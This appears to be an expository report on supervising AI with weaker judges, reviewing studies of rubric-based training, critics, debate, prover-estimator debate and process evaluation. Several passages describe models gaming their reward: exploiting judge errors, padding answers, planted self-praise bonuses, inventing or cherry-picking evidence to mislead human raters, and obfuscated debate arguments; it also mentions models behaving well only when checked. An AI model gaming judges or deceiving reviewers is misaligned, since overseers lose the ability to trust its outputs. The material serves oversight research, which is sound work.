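An audit before training would have poorly predicted the results of training. In medicine, only about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts on the untrained model were false acceptances by the panel's standard. By the end of training, however, the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the weak judge's new passes. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in false acceptances in medicine.

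Part of the rise could occur even if the model has learned nothing about the judge, because the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the model's new passes as the model runs out of real improvements. But ordinary mistakes wouldn't keep raising the weak judge's total score after the panel's score had stopped improving, as happened here.

Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the score from the panel rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

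In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), another team at Scale AI, found a larger decline. They too trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check the results. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for one model peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 20 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would make a judge too generous by the same amount throughout, so it can't make the two scores move in opposite directions. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time, the fall shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

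Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect the answers it writes, and measure how likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model learns to meet the criteria. In training with the weak judges, it stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judges' own scores gave no reason to stop.

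### How the judges went wrong

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had passed. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** An answer warns about bleeding but doesn't tell the patient to call a doctor, and the judge passes a criterion that requires both.
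- **Assuming something the answer leaves out (34.6%).** An answer says to avoid ibuprofen without giving a reason, and the judge credits it with explaining the risk of bleeding.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** An answer discusses blood clots, and the judge accepts this for a criterion about bleeding.

The judges should have been able to avoid many of these errors. The team had told them to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, but the largest single cause of error was still passing answers that missed a required part. A reader doesn't need medical training to notice that an answer never mentions bleeding. These judges often failed to apply criteria that a careful reader could have applied. A judge of a superhuman output may also lack the necessary knowledge.

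The experiment has other limits as a test of weaker judges. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and its answers were well within what human experts can assess. GPT-4o-mini was weaker than the other judges, but probably not weaker than the model it was training. The team also ran each configuration only once.

The panel also makes mistakes. On separate medical and science answers that human experts had marked, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a measure that combines accuracy on passes and failures, where 100 is perfect. The strong training judge scored 80, about the same as the panel's members. The panel may therefore have been wrong about some of the 15% to 28% of new passes it rejected in the strong judge's runs.

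### Better scores and worse answers

Some problems remained even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long. On a 7-point scale, the panel's ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding more content, even if some of it was wrong.

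The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral, however, because its instructions told the judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, the panel's preference for the untrained model was much weaker, at about 57% by majority vote, excluding ties.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

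When points for each criterion are added up, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. That supports their explanation, but the model still did much worse than before training on the physicians' criteria. In creative and other writing tasks, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model, so the reversal doesn't happen everywhere.

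Losses of this kind can occur even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

### AISI's argument about optimisation

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI give a general reason to expect trained systems to make mistakes that their reviewers miss. Training on human approval makes research look right to reviewers, because it lowers the system's reward only for mistakes they notice. Those mistakes become rarer. The ones that remain will therefore resemble those that reviewers overlook, and a later check by similar people is unlikely to find them. Bowkis and colleagues add that the remaining mistakes could become harder to spot as training continues. Their argument is about human reviewers and fuzzy research tasks, and they don't test it.

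An older experiment with human judges supports the main claim. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge a program. Neither reward was designed to encourage deception. The question-answering model was scored by a reward model that imitated people's judgments. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

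After training, people approved more of the outputs, but hardly any more were correct. With one of the two reward models, their false acceptance rate for answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase didn't come from a different set of questions. The model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and its programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. With unlimited time, the judges would probably have caught more.

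The Scale AI results fit the claim that mistakes concentrate where the training judge fails, but give less support to the claim that they become subtler. The three types of error kept nearly the same shares throughout training for both subjects and both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one. The panel could also recognise all of these errors, so they were hard for one judge to catch but not for every judge.

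The flat results under the strong judge could mean that a good judge prevents exploitation, or that it misses the same errors as the panel. The experiment counted only errors that the panel caught, so mistakes that fooled both would have looked like real improvements. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a case of the second kind, in which models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers were using to check them.

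AISI's argument also depends on the system sometimes producing the mistakes that reviewers miss. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting known biases in a judge. In each run, they added a bonus to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. On medical questions, the model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus.

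### How much error training tolerates

Training on imperfect verdicts can still work well. Gupta and Joshi try to explain when it does, and conclude that the kind of error usually matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. As with rubric scores, they shrink the average gap between the reward for a sound answer and the reward for a flawed one to $1 - a - r$, where $a$ is the judge's false acceptance rate and $r$ is its false rejection rate. The model still learns to give sound answers if this gap is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and learns to give flawed answers if it is negative.

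In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the maths questions, which left an average gap of only 0.2 between the rewards for right and wrong answers. A Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard maths test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. But a Llama model's training collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Some Qwen results also need caution, since a version specialised in mathematics gained 21 points on the same test with completely random rewards, possibly because it had seen the problems before.

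Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", a model's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When researchers planted a similar error that worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because doing so gained it too little.

Some errors follow a pattern but give the model nothing to exploit. In one study, incomplete tests passed some wrong programs and raised the training reward by about 8 points, but barely changed accuracy on new problems. False rejections can also do less harm than false acceptances, since they discourage some good answers without rewarding bad ones. One model even learned to avoid them by answering in Chinese, because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English.

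No single level of accuracy seems to make a judge safe to train on. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But Scale AI's weak judge agreed with the panel on only 76% of science verdicts, and the model trained with it still improved by the panel's score.

A weaker judge's errors on superhuman outputs are probably systematic. A judge who doesn't know about the warfarin interaction will pass the same dangerous advice every time, and a model can easily learn to give it. Failing to catch a rare mistake may do no harm if the model never makes that mistake during training. To find out which kind of error a judge makes, the supervisor has to check its verdicts on the model's outputs during training, which again requires someone who knows the right answers.

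## Helping the judge: critics, debate and observed results

Many researchers accept that a weaker judge will misapply clear criteria but still expect supervision to succeed, because the judge can have help. Another model can look for flaws, two models can debate the answer, or the supervisor can try the output and see what happens.

### Critics

A critic is a person or model that looks for faults in an output and reports them to the judge. If a critic objects that weeks of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, the judge only has to look up that interaction, rather than think of every way the advice might cause harm.

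The judge still has to decide whether a critic's objection is true and whether it matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models are better critics, but that their outputs are also harder to criticise. This makes it hard to predict whether critics will keep up with the systems they criticise.

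The judge learns much less when a critic finds nothing than when it finds a flaw. As with a clean security review, the value of the result depends on how often the critic would have found such a flaw if there were one. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer, both may lack the same fact about paracetamol. Critics therefore make most claims that something is absent, such as "the code has no security flaws", only slightly easier to confirm.

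Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps. A strong model answered programming problems or puzzles with coloured grids, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition the strong model only argued for its own answer, an arrangement that researchers call consultancy. In the other, a critic running on the same strong model also said whether it agreed and why. The gain in the last column is in points on a 100-point accuracy score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers:

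| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
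| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judges' false rejection rate hardly changed, but their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, which is the more useful improvement for training.

In all three successful pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the program supposedly failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked far less once a critic had given an opinion. A gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings succeeded, since Qwen3-4B was further behind its partner than Qwen3.5-35B was, yet gained nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers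 acknowledge, but a supervisor could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Tasks with clear evaluation criteria also suit critics unusually well. A critic can prove an answer wrong by pointing to one failing input or one wrong square, but an objection to a research plan rarely comes with such conclusive evidence. If the judge needs the author's expertise to understand the objection, the judge will struggle to evaluate it, just as they struggled to evaluate the plan.

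Adding more critics seems to help mainly by averaging out noise. Jacob Pfau, who wrote the AISI paper with Bowkis, compared two ways of using several critiques of the same answer. Averaging the judge's scores over all the critiques produced a large improvement. Keeping only the critique that lowered the score most added very little, except on one programming benchmark where the answering model could also reply.

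### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models of similar ability defend opposite answers and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Each model has an incentive to criticize the other's answer, because a debater that fails to point out its opponent's mistake may lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a step that calls a shared library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person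 can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

The judge in this example settles one small dispute instead of assessing the whole program, and relies on the debaters to have found the dispute that matters. A debate therefore can't help much when the last dispute takes expertise to settle, or when neither debater knows about the flaw.

Experiments with human judges have given moderately encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only explored the idea. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose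 again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With consultancy, in which one model argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is only slightly better than chance when there are two options. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which judges improved from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

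Weaker AI models gained less consistently. In tests by Carro and colleagues that gave the judge model no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than the reverse. In more varied panels, they switched from wrong to right more often.

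A judge's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether the verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate when they felt sure after a debate. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that when researchers manipulated debates to exploit biases in people's reasoning, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

A debater that trains against a judge has many chances to discover such biases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether extra turns protect a judge too weak to solve the problems itself. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when one model answered, a critic replied and the first model responded to the criticism. They deteriorated sooner without the final response, and soonest without the critic. With all three turns, the weak judge trained a model almost as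 accurate as one trained by a stronger judge with two turns. The weak judge's verdicts still got worse during training, at about the same rate as the stronger judge's. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate also assumes that the honest side can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error neither side can locate.

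A dishonest debater can win even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, she might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes of similar size. A quick test shows that the number is composite, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. She splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so the one he challenges will probably be true. She splits that range into ten again, and so on, until the judge checks a single number, correctly finds that it isn't a factor, and declares her the winner.

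Here the judge could run the quick test, but most claims don't have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments like this also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

In their remedy, prover-estimator debate, the prover still splits the claim into parts. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to name the faulty step. The prover then has to choose one part and bet that its probability is too high or too low.

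For the large composite number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. He can also say that the number is almost certainly not prime, because he expects exactly one of the ten to be false. Suppose the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of the claims, and the truth then comes out. If the claim is true she gains 0.1, and if it is false she loses 0.9. As she doesn't know which claim is false, her expected gain is

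$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

She can profit only if she knows something about the factor's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. In the full protocol, the debate continues by splitting the part she chose. The rewards in each round depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with his earlier ones, and a person judges only the final, smallest question.

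Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without using vastly more computation than the prover. This holds only if each split has few parts, because their bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

The protocol also sacrifices some true arguments. Suppose the number really is prime and the prover is honest, but the estimator stubbornly gives each claim 90% and denies the conclusion. She can win 0.1 by betting that any of his probabilities is too low. If her argument had 1,000 parts, he could deny the conclusion by giving each part 99.9%, and she would win only 0.001. To guarantee her a useful reward, the argument has to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

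$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

An argument that needs every one of its 1,000 parts has a $\rho$ of 1,000. A claim that most studies support a drug can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho$ is 4. The prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ for a debate with $d$ levels of splitting. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1/256.

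Rejecting delicate arguments is safer than accepting false ones, but it means rejecting many good arguments too. An ordinary mathematical proof, for example, fails if any step fails, so a proof checker such as Lean suits it better than this kind of debate. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error.

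The theorem also assumes that the person's final answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will hold for AI safety research. One small question in such a debate might be how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one, and experts could still disagree about that. Splitting a question into smaller ones helps if they are easier to judge, but they may still be hard.

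### Observed results

A supervisor can sometimes check a criterion by trying the output and observing the result. For example, a doctor who doubts some advice about warfarin can try it and, over the following weeks, test how quickly the patient's blood clots. The tests can reveal a danger that nobody would have found by reading the advice, including one that depends on an undiscovered mechanism.

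Even when results can be observed, someone has to decide which ones to measure and whether the output caused them. Rare harms also take many trials to detect. If 300 patients follow the advice and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be 1%, because at that rate all 300 would escape harm about one time in 20. For the same reason, a lack of break-ins so far does little to confirm that no attacker can get into a website.

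Other criteria are dangerous to test this way. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues at AISI, Charlie Griffin describes this problem as a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does to people, while giving it to patients is a direct test, but a patient may die before anyone learns that the drug has failed.

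A developer who wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, having it trade first with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually try to raise the value of a whole company. Even meeting a vague criterion such as "this is a good document about company culture" may later have a measurable effect on profits. Griffin thinks alignment research may have no equivalent, because developers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. The safer substitute is to test whether the research looks good to human reviewers, which again relies on a judge weaker than the system.

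Other researchers think there will be safe chances to learn. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who argues that AI has progressed so smoothly that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned models on a small scale to see which remedies work. Griffin acknowledges that the main uncertainty is how much lessons from present models will apply to superhuman ones.

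### Judging the process

The supervisor can also judge the system that produced an output instead of the output itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation. Patients do something similar when they choose a surgeon by training and record, without being able to assess the operation.

Process-focused evaluation can use a model's behaviour in tests and what researchers can see of its internal workings. A hospital that relies on a model's track record no longer needs each answer judged, but it needs to know whether the model's performance on questions that pharmacologists can check carries over to questions they can't.

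Carlsmith thinks that behavioural tests can be extremely powerful evidence about this, as long as the model isn't deliberately misleading its testers. A model that behaves well only when it expects a check would pass the tests and fail later. He is less sure how far help with judging outputs can go, and finds it hard to see how it would let ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research.

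Carlsmith also expects some research to be much easier to evaluate than the rest. People have a good record of judging experiments and mathematics, but a worse one in areas such as philosophy and futurism, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to study how models generalise. Supervisors would then have better evidence about generalisation, but they would still have to judge how well experimental findings carry over to other research.

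### Leike and the AISI researchers

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, published an optimistic assessment in 2026 titled *Alignment is not solved*. He reports that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have reliable labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He also says that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people can't understand what a model is doing.

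Leike nevertheless thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, because people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He says people can still read and understand the work of a model at that level.

Leike adds that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. For example, an auditing model puts another model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and a judge model scores the tested model's behavior. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available, and by this measure Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months in 2025. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, training on it and refining it until it is hard for models to exploit. Models could also repeat the most interesting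 experiments many times.

Pfau replied that this plan doesn't account for errors that many models share. Scientists correct one another's errors partly because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake. He also doubts that people can isolate the fuzzy judgments and check them. A model that writes research code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, too many for people to recheck. He also expects these judgments to get worse as models move beyond the human examples they learned from.

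Repeating an experiment, as Leike suggests, catches flukes and some coding mistakes, but it won't help if every repetition measures the wrong thing. Refining a rubric has a similar weakness, since someone has to notice how a model has exploited it. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems could produce so much research that reviewers miss more errors, and that some errors may be unlike any a human researcher would make.

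Pfau and his colleagues give good reasons to expect shared errors, but they don't measure how often such errors survive review in alignment research. Judge models often make the same mistakes on rubric items, which supports part of their case. Leike has evidence of real improvement, though mostly on behaviour that current auditors can recognise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic methods of helping the judge had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

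Leike and his critics agree that superhuman outputs remain a problem, but they disagree about whether people can judge human-level research well enough to build a trustworthy helper first.

### Overall judgment without criteria

Supervisors can't make up for an ability the judge lacks by dropping written criteria and asking whether an output is good overall, because the same judge gives the overall mark. A judge who doesn't know about the interaction between paracetamol and warfarin will give the dangerous answer a high mark with or without a rubric. Overall judgment has an advantage when the judge can recognise quality but can't describe it, as with jokes.

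Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested both approaches on tasks that are hard to reduce to criteria. They trained a small Qwen model to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A much stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton then measured how much of that improvement they could get with a judge no stronger than the model in training:

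| How the weak judge gave the reward | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended overall scores | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics that the expert model wrote from its own feedback | about 35% | about 35% |

Rubrics helped a lot with stories but not at all with plans. With either method, the model eventually learned to raise the weak judge's score while the expert's score fell, so Ye and Benton had to consult the expert to know when to stop.

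Training the judge on the expert's written assessments worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and for plans it recovered all of it with 10 times fewer. Ye and Benton also found that judges trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons, were much easier to exploit. A weak judge can therefore learn a good deal from a little expert feedback, as long as an expert can still assess the work.
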